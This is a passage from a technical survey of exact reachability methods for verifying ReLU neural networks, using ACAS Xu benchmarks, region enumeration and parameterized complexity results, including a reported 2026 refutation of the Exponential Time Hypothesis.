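Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, used such sets for retraining. They computed all the unsafe input regions of a network, took the corners of those regions as training examples with corrected outputs, retrained, and repeated until no unsafe region remained. They used corners because the network is affine on each region, so the worst violation of a linear property is always at a corner. The method repaired every network they tried, in collision avoidance and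 in landing a simulated rocket, with little loss of performance. For the rocket, they penalised unsafe actions during reinforcement learning instead of supplying corrected outputs.

### The first results on ACAS Xu

In 2019 Tran and colleagues ran 17 ACAS Xu queries on an Amazon cloud machine with 96 cores and 384 GB of memory. The two exact geometric methods, with stars and with polyhedra, used 90 of the cores. The comparison was with Reluplex, the 2017 solver of Katz and colleagues, which couldn't use more than one core. Four of the 17 queries show the range of the results, in seconds:

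| Property and network | Reluplex | Polyhedra | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1, network 1-1 | 5,986 | over 3,600 | 1,481 |
| Property 2, network 5-1 | 1,097 | over 3,600 | 17.8 |
| Property 3, network 2-8 | 653 | 1,153 | 31.0 |
| Property 3, network 5-7 | 42 | 275 | 7.7 |

They report that stars were 18.9 times faster than Reluplex on average. The speedup of more than 70 times over polyhedra, mentioned in the previous section, is rough because the polyhedron method hit its one-hour limit on 7 of the 17 queries. On the 10 it finished, stars were 36 to 80 times faster.

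The star method's speed advantage over Reluplex in 2019 came from parallel computing, and the algorithm itself was about as fast as Reluplex. For property 3 on network 2-8, the star method took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on 10 cores, compared with 653 seconds for Reluplex. About 95% of the star method's time went into building the reachable set, which can be reused to check further properties on the same inputs without running the network analysis again.

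The exact method did less well on image classifiers. On a network with 140 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, it proved that changing every pixel of one image by up to 0.0058 leaves the label unchanged. For larger changes, it produced so many stars that it ran out of memory. On four larger networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it reached the one-hour limit without a result.

### Storing corners and faces instead

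Finding a neuron's range over a star requires solving linear programs, whereas a method that stores the polytope's corners only has to evaluate z at each corner. But to cut the polytope efficiently, it also has to track which corners share an edge.

*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) stores this information in the face lattice, which records every face of the polytope, from corners and edges up to the polytope itself, and which faces contain which. When a hyperplane cuts the polytope, each face with corners strictly on both sides splits in two, and the cut through it forms a new face of one dimension less. Cutting an edge creates a new corner, and cutting a polygon creates a new edge. Faces that lie entirely on one side stay the same.

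The lattice can be large, since a box in n dimensions has 3ⁿ non-empty faces, counting the box itself. That is 243 faces for the 5 inputs of an ACAS Xu network, 59,049 for 10 inputs and about 3.5 billion for 20.

In *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*, Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021) store less by using a facet-vertex incidence matrix. It has one row for each facet (a face with one dimension fewer than the polytope) and one column for each corner, with a 1 wherever the facet contains the corner. For the ACAS Xu input box, the matrix has 10 rows and 32 columns. The other faces can be worked out from it. For example, two corners share an edge exactly when no third corner lies on all the facets they have in common.

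A layer's affine map changes the coordinates of the corners but not the matrix. A ReLU can flatten a set so that its corners no longer span the same shape. The method can still keep the structure of the input region that produced the set and pair each corner of that region with its current value. This works because the network is affine on that region.

Each split in the running example takes little arithmetic. At the input corners (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, -1) and (-1, 1), z₁ is 2, 0, -2 and 0, so the first neuron is unstable. The cut passes through the two corners where z₁ = 0 and divides the square into two triangles without creating a new corner. In the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, -1) and (-1, 1), z₂ is 0, 2 and -2 at those corners, so the second neuron is unstable too. The cut crosses the edge from (1, -1) to (-1, 1) halfway, at the origin, which becomes a new corner. The other triangle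 splits in the same way, which gives the four input regions in the table above without solving any linear programs. Since the method already has the corners of each input region, it can also trace unsafe outputs back to their inputs, as stars can.

In their repair work, Yang and colleagues added a filter to this method. Before a set enters a layer, they enclose its possible outputs in one larger convex set. If the enclosure doesn't overlap the unsafe set, they discard the original set, along with all the pieces it would have split into. Combined with a search that follows one set at a time, this made the analysis five times faster and halved its memory use. The enclosures needed a special representation because each unstable neuron would double the number of corners in a plain list. Enclosing a set with 32 corners across 50 unstable neurons would take 32 × 2⁵⁰ corners, about 3.6 × 10¹⁶.

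### Where methods based on corners fail

Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, store only the list of corners. After each affine map, their algorithm recomputes which corners share an edge. It rules out a pair if their midpoint is a weighted average of the corners that remain when one of the two is left out. The algorithm then adds a point wherever an edge crosses one of the hyperplanes zᵢ = 0, adds the origin if the polytope contains it, and groups all the points by sign pattern. Each group becomes one piece of the layer's output.

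The algorithm as published can miss outputs, although Zago and colleagues present a proof that it computes the exact reachable set. It cuts only the polytope's original edges, but a cut also creates new edges, which the next hyperplane can cross. For example, a network could have inputs x₁ and x₂ in [-1, 1], hidden neurons with z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ and z₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 2, and the output y = a₃ − 2a₁ − 2a₂. The output simplifies to y = 2 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose maximum is 2, at x = (0, 0). The algorithm adds the midpoints of the square's four sides, but not the centre, where the two cuts meet. The origin test doesn't help, because z at the centre is (0, 0, 2), not (0, 0, 0). Since y is 0 at the corners and 1 at the midpoints, the algorithm reports a maximum of 1 and would accept the false property y ≤ 1.5. Cutting by one hyperplane at a time and updating the edges after each cut would fix this.

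They tested the algorithm on the first ACAS Xu property, using a machine with 40 processors and a limit of 24 hours per network. The algorithm reported that the property holds on 43 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other two. Because of the gap, these 43 answers aren't proofs, though Katz and colleagues had already proved the property on 41 networks. Under the same conditions, an implementation of Xiang and colleagues' method finished none of the 45. The experiments didn't include stars.

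The most useful result in Zago and colleagues is about what happens when one tries to reduce the number of pieces. One version of their algorithm replaces all the pieces by their convex hull after each layer. On one ACAS Xu network, the corner counts were as follows:

| | Separate pieces: corners in total | Number of pieces | One convex hull: corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| After one layer | 580 | 42 | 323 |
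| After two layers | 2,502 | 149 | 313,286 |

The missing corners change the exact figures but barely affect the contrast between the single hull and the separate pieces. After two layers, the single hull has 125 times as many corners as the 149 pieces combined, so the approximation, which was meant to save time, was slower. Merging only small groups of pieces gave totals in between. Each piece is an affine image of a region in the 5-dimensional input space, so it has at most 5 dimensions, and the pieces averaged 17 corners each. Their hull can extend in all 50 dimensions of the layer, where a polytope can have far more corners for its size.

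So using corners is practical when the input has few dimensions and the method keeps the pieces separate. With many inputs, as in the previous section's image example, the input box alone has too many corners.

### Path enumeration

In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) returned to stars and looked for ways to visit the same pieces faster. They treat the computation as a tree in which each split is a fork and each path from the root to a leaf is one sign pattern of the whole network. They measured every change on 180 queries (properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks), with a limit of 10 minutes per query on a laptop with a 6-core Xeon processor and 32 GB of memory.

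The first change was to process the stars depth-first. The original method finishes a layer for all the stars before starting the next. A depth-first search follows one star to the output, checks it, and then returns to the most recent fork. This raised the number of queries settled within the time limit from about 90 to about 120. Nearly all of the gain came from violated properties, where the search can stop at the first unsafe star. To prove a property, both orders have to visit every path, and they took about the same time. The depth-first order also saves memory, because at most one star is waiting for each split on the current path, which is never more than 300 stars for these networks.

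The remaining changes mostly reduce the number of linear programs. Bak (2020) explained in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that needless copying of sets took most of the original code's running time. Once that was fixed, the bottleneck was finding the neurons' ranges. But the algorithm doesn't need the ranges, only whether each neuron can take both signs.

We can use this by carrying a sample point with each star. If zᵢ is positive at the sample point, its maximum over the star is also positive, so we only need the linear program for the minimum. The neuron is stable if the minimum is at least 0 and unstable otherwise. In the running example, z₁ = 0.5 at the sample point (0.5, 0). The solver finds a minimum of -2 at the input (-1, -1), so the neuron is unstable. That input lies in the negative half, so it can serve as that half's sample point after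 the split.

The next step uses the untightened zonotope from the previous section to avoid even that linear program where possible. The sample point and the zonotope together settled about 145 of the 180 queries.

The zonotope gradually becomes too loose to help if it is not updated after cuts, so Bak and colleagues shrink the box in which its coefficients lie. The precise method finds the smallest box that contains the star's coefficients, which takes two linear programs per coefficient after every cut. The faster method uses simple geometry to find the smallest box around the part of the old box that satisfies only the newest inequality.

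In the running example, the box for (x₁, x₂) is the square from -1 to 1 in both coordinates. The fast way can't shrink it using x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 or x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, because each inequality alone still allows x₁ to reach -1. Together they require x₁ ≥ 0, but only the precise way considers both at once. The fast way was still better overall on the ACAS Xu queries, because the extra precision didn't justify solving the linear programs it required. So tightening a zonotope can be worthwhile if it needs no linear programs.

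Computing the signs of a whole layer before the first split gave a smaller gain. If a neuron is stable over a star, it is stable over every piece of that star, so one test replaces a test in each piece. Unstable neurons need another test in each piece, so the early test can waste effort, but overall it helped slightly.

With all these changes and 12 parallel threads, the tool, nnenum, settled all 180 queries in under 10 minutes each. On property 9 of network 3-3, the original star implementation took 12,576 seconds and nnenum took 88. Both visited 338,600 paths, so the speedup came from cutting the time per path from 37 milliseconds to about a quarter of a millisecond. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, took 15,235 seconds on the same query. Stars and Reluplex had been roughly equal on one core in 2019, so most of the difference a year later was due to careful implementation.

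Processing each path faster doesn't help if there are too many paths. The seventh property covers the network's whole input space, and nnenum visited hundreds of millions of paths in 5,948 seconds before it found a violation. A method that bounds many paths at once can be quicker. Neurify, which encloses the outputs using intervals and splits where the enclosure is too loose, found one in 804 seconds.

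Enumeration also can't take advantage of a property that is easy to prove. The first ACAS Xu property limits one output to 1500, and on network 1-1 that output is always below 1. A very rough enclosure is enough to prove the property, but an exact method still has to follow every path to the end. Bak and colleagues call Neurify the clear winner on this property. On properties 2 to 4, nnenum was faster on most queries that took more than about two seconds.

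### Other piecewise linear activations

The splitting algorithm works for any activation that consists of finitely many affine pieces. A leaky ReLU outputs z when z is positive and a small multiple of z, such as 0.1z, when z is negative. The only change to the algorithm is that when neuron i is negative, it multiplies the i-th entry and row by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero.

With this leaky ReLU in the running example, the four hidden pieces form a quadrilateral with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (-0.2, 0) and (0, -0.2). Now y₁ ranges from -0.2 to 2, so y₁ ≤ 2.5 still holds. None of the four pieces is flat or lies inside another, so deleting redundant pieces would no longer shorten the list. But a leaky ReLU makes polyhedra in half-space form easier to handle, because its map is invertible on every piece and so never flattens one.

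An activation that clips z to the interval from -1 to 1 has three pieces, so each neuron can split a star into three. N neurons can therefore produce up to 3ᴺ stars. In the running example, all nine combinations occur, but four of them each occur at only one point of the diamond. The hidden values fill the square from -1 to 1 in both coordinates, and y₁ ranges from -2 to 2.

Max pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, the algorithm makes up to four stars, one for each number that could be the largest, and adds three inequalities to each star requiring that number to be at least as large as the others. Bak and colleagues list max pooling, average pooling and convolutional layers among those that exact path enumeration can handle. Average pooling and convolution are affine, so they cause no splits.

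Smooth activations such as the sigmoid are curved everywhere, so no finite number of splits makes them affine. For networks that use them, a method built on polytopes can only enclose the reachable set.

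## Walking through the linear regions of the input space

The splitting algorithm pushes sets through the network and cuts them along the way. Cutting the input set into linear regions and applying each region's affine function to it gives the same exact answer. In the running example, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 cut the square into four triangles, whose images are the four output pieces found in the previous section. Working in the input space makes it easier to bound the number of pieces in advance and lets a program move from each piece to its neighbours.

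### How many regions there can be

In the first hidden layer, each neuron's input is an affine function of x, so the points where it equals 0 form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). A finite set of hyperplanes is called an arrangement.

Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions into which n hyperplanes can cut d-dimensional space. Suppose n − 1 hyperplanes are already in place and we add one more. The new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the old ones cut it into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so

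R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

Since R(0, d) = R(n, 0) = 1 and binomial coefficients follow the same addition rule, the solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

Two lines in the plane give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions. Three lines give at most 7, although three neurons have 8 sign patterns. For the 50 neurons and 5 inputs of ACAS Xu's first layer, the sum 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 gives the limit of 2,369,936 mentioned in the previous section.

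Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) point out in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that, for a fixed number of inputs, the sum grows only like nᵈ/d!. But if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, as is usually the case for images, the sum is 2ⁿ and the bound is useless.

A neuron in the second layer has a different affine input on each first-layer region. Its zero set is flat inside a region but can bend at the border. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, describe the result as a new arrangement inside every old region. If the second layer has n₂ neurons, it cuts each region into at most R(n₂, d) pieces, and so on, so a network with L hidden layers has at most

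R(n₁, d) × R(n₂, d) × … × R(n_L, d)

regions. For the six layers of an ACAS Xu network, this is about 1.8 × 10³⁸. That is far below the 2 × 10⁹⁰ sign patterns, but still hopeless to enumerate.

Real networks have far fewer regions than this, partly because regions lose dimensions as they pass through the layers. In the running example, the triangle where both neurons are inactive shrinks to a point, so no later layer could cut it. The triangle where only the first neuron is active becomes a segment, which n further neurons could cut into at most n + 1 pieces.

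Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, show a random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons each that has 166 regions, while the product bound allows 3,136. They cite Nᵈ, where N is the total number of neurons and d is the number of inputs, as a better rule of thumb. It gives 400 for this network and 2.4 × 10¹² for an ACAS Xu network. They know of no accurate way to estimate the number without listing the regions, and exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer.

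Published counts of linear regions aren't always comparable because papers define a region differently. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use. In one of their examples, a network with six hidden neurons, the count ranges from 3 to 7 depending on the definition. The programs below count each full-dimensional set with its own sign pattern as a separate region, even if a neighbouring set has the same affine function.

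### Moving from region to region

Vincent and Schwager's algorithm explores the regions as one would explore a maze, keeping a record of where it has been:

1. Run the network on one point of the input set and note the sign pattern.
2. With these signs fixed, write every neuron's input as an affine function of x. This gives one inequality per neuron, and the input set adds its own.
3. Drop each inequality in turn and use a linear program to see how far the others let its left side go. If the left side can pass the limit, the inequality is a true facet of the region. Otherwise it is redundant.
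4. For each facet inside the input set, work out the sign pattern on the other side, and add it to a waiting list unless it is already on record.
5. Take the next pattern from the list and return to step 2, until the list is empty.

In the running example, we can start at (0.5, 0), where both neurons are active. Without the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the sum could fall to -2, so this inequality defines a facet, and by symmetry so does x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The inequality x₁ ≥ -1 is redundant because the other two already force x₁ ≥ 0. Crossing either facet leads to a triangle where only one neuron is active. From either of these triangles, the only new neighbour is the triangle where both neurons are inactive. All its neighbours are already recorded, so the search ends after four regions.

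Step 4 is harder in deep networks because flipping one neuron can flip others in later layers. For example, if a second-layer neuron's input is a₁, it switches on when the first neuron does. Vincent and Schwager prove a rule that covers all such cases. Each neuron's input changes continuously across the border, so a neuron can flip only if its input is zero on the entire shared facet. The program checks only those neurons.

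Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) avoid this complication in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* by working in levels. They visit the regions of the first layer, and inside each one they visit the regions made by the second layer, and so on. Within a level, crossing a facet flips exactly one sign. At the start of each level, they also check which hyperplanes pass through the area and ignore the others, so a small input set can be manageable even in a large network.

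The search provably finds every region. A straight segment can join a point in one region to a point in any other region at the same level. The points can be chosen so that the segment crosses the hyperplanes one at a time, and each crossing then leads to a neighbour that the search would have found.

Solving the linear programs in step 3 takes most of the computation. An ACAS Xu region starts with 310 inequalities, 300 from the neurons and 10 from the input box, and in the worst case each needs its own linear program. Vincent and Schwager report that a simple bounding-box test can first remove as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities. Memory is less of a problem because the record stores only each region's sign pattern, which takes 300 bits, so a million regions fit in about 38 MB.

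The search can also run in parallel efficiently, because the cuts inside one first-layer region don't depend on those inside another. Drammis and colleagues used this parallelism and measured a running time that grew linearly with the number of regions. Sampling random inputs and collecting their sign patterns would be simpler, but hitting a region that fills a fraction p of the volume takes 1/p samples on average. *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (2024) recommends exact enumeration for this reason.

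With one hidden layer, one could list the regions' corners instead of the regions, since the output is linear within each region and so is largest at a corner. For n neurons and d inputs, *An Efficient Algorithm for Vertex Enumeration of Arrangement* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that takes time proportional to nd⁴ per corner, provided no more than d hyperplanes meet at a point. Avis and Fukuda's reverse search takes time proportional to n²d per corner. Ignoring constant factors, the new method is faster only if n is greater than d³. With five inputs, the layer would need more than 125 neurons, so the new method would not be faster for a layer of 50.

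### Running times

To check a property, the program solves a linear program on each region and stops at the first violation. Vincent and Schwager tested the third ACAS Xu property on four networks, with one core per method. The times are in seconds:

| Network | Result | Region traversal | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-7 | violated | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
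| 1-8 | violated | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| 3-8 | proved | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| 5-6 | proved | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

The first two rows are less impressive than they look. Xu and colleagues found that every network that violates property 3 or 4 does so in the first region visited. A few random test inputs might have revealed these violations just as well. Property 2 was harder, and most of its violations turned up within 10,000 regions. The depth-first star search in the previous section also stops early.

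The last two rows are the better test because a proof requires visiting every region. In those rows, traversal was faster than both solvers but took about twice as long as the face lattice method, which doesn't use linear programs.

The time per region varies widely. Vincent and Schwager's largest case was a network that models an aircraft steering along a runway by camera. The network has only two inputs, the aircraft's sideways position and its heading, but it has 93,298 regions. Listing them took 44 hours, or 1.7 seconds each.

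Xu and colleagues also tested a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons. When each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, they found misclassified variants for 11 of 50 images and proved the other 39 safe. With changes of up to 0.05, the search sometimes passed through more than 10,000 regions before finding the first violation.

### Restricting the network to a line or a plane

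If the number of regions grows like Nᵈ, we can limit it by making d small. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a tool that computes the exact regions on a line or flat polygon in the input space, however many inputs the network has.

In two dimensions, there are fewer regions and each cut is very simple. The tool stores a polygon as a list of corners in counter-clockwise order, so neighbouring entries are the ends of an edge. To cut the polygon where a neuron's input is zero, the tool evaluates the input at each corner and finds the two edges where the sign changes. It adds a corner on each of these edges and splits the list in two at the new corners. It needs no linear programs and no separate record of edges.

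Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried extending the algorithm to more dimensions, but it then had to track all the faces, as the face lattice method does, and the overhead was too large.

They tested SyReNN on eight slices of an ACAS Xu network, fixing the intruder's heading and both speeds and varying its position. The slices had between 30,769 and 38,965 regions (the rule of thumb would give 300² = 90,000), and each took 10 to 13 seconds on 16 cores. For comparison, they divided the same slices into a grid and ran DeepPoly, which bounds the outputs, on each cell. With 625 cells, this took 8 to 10 seconds and left most of the interesting area undecided. With 10,000 cells, it took over two minutes and was still imprecise near the boundaries between advisories.

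Computing the linear regions along a line is practical even for image classifiers. SyReNN took 21, 183 and 616 seconds to do this for three convolutional networks, with 100 lines through the input space of each.

A slice is useful for finding and understanding faults, but it can't prove a property of the whole network. A plane has no volume in a five-dimensional box, so a network that behaves correctly on all eight slices may still fail between them. SyReNN also uses ordinary floating-point numbers, so the corners it computes are slightly inexact.

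### From outputs back to inputs

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. The previous section used stars to find the preimage of the outputs that violate y₁ ≤ 1.5, and a list of linear regions can be used the same way. If the network is f(x) = Cx + d on a region P, the points of P whose outputs satisfy Ay ≤ b are those where ACx ≤ b − Ad, whether or not C is invertible.

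*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) computes the preimage of each ACAS Xu advisory on a two-dimensional slice of the input space and colours it in, giving an exact map of the network's decisions on that slice. The map shows a band of intruder positions, behind and to the left of the aircraft, where the network advises a weak left turn towards the intruder. Sampling on a grid could miss such a band if it were narrow enough.

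A preimage can sometimes be computed without visiting every region. If the network has a continuous inverse, the preimage of a connected set is connected, so the search can start inside the preimage and expand only from regions that intersect it. Vincent and Schwager test for invertibility by comparing the signs of certain determinants across all the regions.

One network trained to predict the motion of an oscillator passed this test. Ten applications of it in a row form a function with 33,946 regions, but the search for one preimage visited only 2,735 of them and took 1 minute instead of 16. The running example would fail the test because it sends a whole triangle to the origin.

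### Networks built from a single arrangement

For a network with one hidden layer, the linear regions are the cells of a single hyperplane arrangement. Ferlez and Shoukry use this to prove that such a network can be verified in time polynomial in the number of neurons, if the number of inputs is fixed. Their algorithm lists the regions by reverse search and solves one linear program per region for each inequality in the property. The argument fails for deeper networks because the boundaries between their regions can bend.

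They prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which are deep but without the bending. Such a network computes N affine functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of M chosen groups of these functions, and outputs the largest of the M minima. Any continuous piecewise affine function can be written in this form. In the running example, y₁ equals max(0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁), which uses four functions and four groups of one.

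The output equals one of the N functions, and which one depends only on how their values are ordered. The order can change only where two of the functions are equal, and each pair gives one hyperplane. So N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes are enough to cut the input space into regions where the output is affine. For y₁, the six pairs give four different lines, x₁ + x₂ = 0, x₁ = x₂, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, which cut the square into eight regions. This is twice as many regions as necessary, but they all come from a single hyperplane arrangement.

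With d inputs, the proven running time grows like M × N²ᵈ⁺³, multiplied by the time for one linear program. The exponent of N is 7 for two inputs and 13 for five, so the algorithm can be slow even though its running time is polynomial in N. Ferlez and Shoukry's experiments used random networks with two inputs and up to 64 affine functions, for which the arrangement has at most 2,033,137 regions. The time to list the regions grew almost exactly in proportion to their number.

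The theorem gives the running time in terms of the size of the lattice network, which may be much larger than an ordinary network that computes the same function. In some deep networks, the number of different affine functions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a lattice network has to store every one. Converting such a network before verifying it would therefore take exponential time. In other cases the lattice form is compact, because it stores a function once even if the function applies in many separate regions.

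## How fast the cost must grow

Every known exact method can take exponential time on some networks. To find out whether a better algorithm could avoid this, researchers compare verification with problems believed to be hard. Their conclusions depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, and one of these assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

### Hiding a logic puzzle in a network

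A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. In 2017 Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete.

The usual way to prove hardness is to encode 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. A network with one hidden layer can encode the whole list:

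1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. Each clause adds up its parts, which gives s = p + (1 − q) + r in the example, and contributes 1 − ReLU(1 − s) to the output. This is 1 if s is at least 1, and less otherwise.
3. Each variable x contributes ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), its distance from ½, which reaches ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Without step 3, setting every input to ½ would give s = 1.5 in every clause, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. With m clauses and n variables, the output y can reach m + n/2 if and only if a solution exists. A fast way to decide whether y always stays below m + n/2 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

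Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the problem stays NP-hard even for simple properties and networks with just one layer. They also filled a gap in the original proof that the problem is in NP. A violating input serves as a proof that can be checked quickly only if its coordinates, which are real numbers, don't have too many digits. Their 2022 paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, proves directly that polynomially many digits are enough.

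Unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt, in any proof format some properties that hold have no proof of polynomial length.

### When there are few inputs

The encoding above needs one input per logical variable, so it leaves open whether the problem is also hard for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. Parameterized complexity addresses this question by measuring the running time against both the length N of the problem's description and a parameter, here the number of inputs d.

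A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) × Nᶜ, where f can be any function but c doesn't depend on d. An algorithm that takes Nᵈ steps also runs in polynomial time for each fixed d, but it is far slower. For N = 300 and d = 5, 2ᵈ × N is 9,600 and Nᵈ is about 2.4 × 10¹².

Some questions about networks are tractable in this sense. One is whether a single ReLU layer is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output, as Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) showed in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*. The running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, where d is the input dimension. For d = 5, the first factor is only 7,776.

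Problems that do not seem tractable fall into a series of classes called W[1], W[2] and so on. The standard problem in W[1] is to find a clique, a group of k nodes in a graph all connected to one another. Trying every group among n nodes takes about nᵏ steps, and no known algorithm keeps k out of the exponent of n. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as finding a clique.

The higher classes allow more complicated conditions on the k chosen items. In W[t], a logic circuit of fixed depth checks the choice, and any path through it contains at most t gates with more than two inputs. Researchers believe all these classes are different. If they are, no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

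### From cliques to networks

The main results come from Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They ask whether a network f with d inputs ever outputs a positive value, which is one of the simplest verification questions. They count the output layer, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers. The running example has ℓ = 2, and ACAS Xu has ℓ = 7.

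They prove that for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, this question is W[ℓ − 1]-hard with respect to d. For one hidden layer, they start from a version of the clique problem in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The construction uses one network input per colour:

1. Give every node a different whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 have this property.
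2. For each colour, add a function of that colour's input that is 0 almost everywhere but has a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of each node of that colour.
3. For each pair of colours, add a function of the sum of their two inputs, with a spike of height 1 at the sum for each edge between those colours.

Each spike takes three ReLUs. The spike for a node with number w is ReLU(8(x − w) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − w)) + ReLU(8(x − w) − 1), which is 1 at x = w and 0 once x is more than 1/8 away.

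Suppose the red nodes are 1 and 2, the blue nodes 4 and 8, and the green nodes 13 and 21, with edges 1–8, 8–21 and 2–21. At the input (1, 8, 21), all three colour functions equal 1. The red–blue function is also 1 at 1 + 8 = 9, and the blue–green function is 1 at 8 + 21 = 29. But there is no edge 1–21, so the red–green function is 0 at 1 + 21 = 22, and the output is 5. Adding that edge would complete a clique and raise the output to 6.

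In general, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a clique exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. Inputs between the node numbers can't change this. If every colour function is positive, each input is within 1/8 of a node's number, so each sum is within 1/4 of the sum for that pair of nodes. The spikes for other edges are too far from that sum to affect the output. Subtracting k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 from the output therefore gives a network that is positive somewhere exactly when the graph has a clique.

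For deeper networks, the k inputs specify which k variables of a logical formula are true, and each further layer evaluates one level of ANDs or ORs. This is why every extra layer raises the class by one. The same networks settle several related questions:

| Question | One hidden layer | ℓ − 1 hidden layers, ℓ ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Is some output positive? | W[1]-hard | W[ℓ − 1]-hard |
| Does every number occur as an output? | W[1]-hard | W[ℓ − 1]-hard |
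| Do two inputs share an output? | fixed-parameter tractable | W[ℓ − 2]-hard |
| Is some output different from 0? | polynomial | W[ℓ − 2]-hard |

Approximation doesn't make verification easier. Even estimating the maximum over a box to within a factor of a million is W[ℓ − 1]-hard, because the estimate would reveal whether the maximum is positive.

Deciding whether a network can produce a positive output is NP-hard even with a single input, if there is no limit on depth. In the proof, Froese and colleagues write the k choices as the digits of one large number, and the network's early layers extract the digits one by one.

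### Is listing the regions the best we can do?

Froese and colleagues show that if each layer has at most n neurons, listing the linear regions and solving linear programs on each takes n^((ℓ − 1)d) time multiplied by a polynomial in N. This is polynomial for fixed d and ℓ, but the exponent for ACAS Xu is 30. OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which Sophie Huiberts described in November 2026, speeds up each linear program in theory, but the number of programs to solve is still exponential.

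W-hardness suggests that d must appear in the exponent, but it would allow a smaller exponent such as √d. To rule that out, Froese and colleagues used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with m variables in 2^o(m) time, where o(m) is any function that grows more slowly than m. If the hypothesis is true, finding a clique of k nodes in a graph of n nodes takes time n to a power proportional to k. Since the network in the reduction has about as many inputs as the clique has nodes, verification would then need an exponent proportional to d, and listing the regions would be essentially optimal.

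Six weeks after Froese and colleagues published the extended version of their paper in September 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) dates the discovery to 16 October and the version for the proof checker Lean to the next day. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time and also counts the solutions. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

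We no longer have even a conditional proof that listing the regions is essentially optimal, but we don't have a faster verifier either. The argument showed that a fast verifier would give a fast clique algorithm, which would give a fast 3-SAT algorithm. It did not show the reverse, that a fast 3-SAT algorithm would give a fast verifier. A verifier whose exponent grows more slowly than d would still be a breakthrough in finding cliques.

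The NP-hardness and W-hardness results still hold because their proofs don't rely on the hypothesis. The new algorithm isn't polynomial, so P ≠ NP is as plausible as before. The case that W[1]-hard problems are intractable is somewhat weaker, because the hypothesis would have implied it and it must now be assumed separately.

### Shallow networks as pairs of zonotopes

For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, the question about positive outputs has an exact geometric equivalent. A single ReLU can be written as a maximum, since ReLU(w·x) is the largest value of λ(w·x) for λ between 0 and 1. In a sum of ReLUs, we can choose each λ separately, so

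The sum ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x) equals the maximum of z·x over all z = λ₁w₁ + … + λₙwₙ with every λᵢ in [0, 1].

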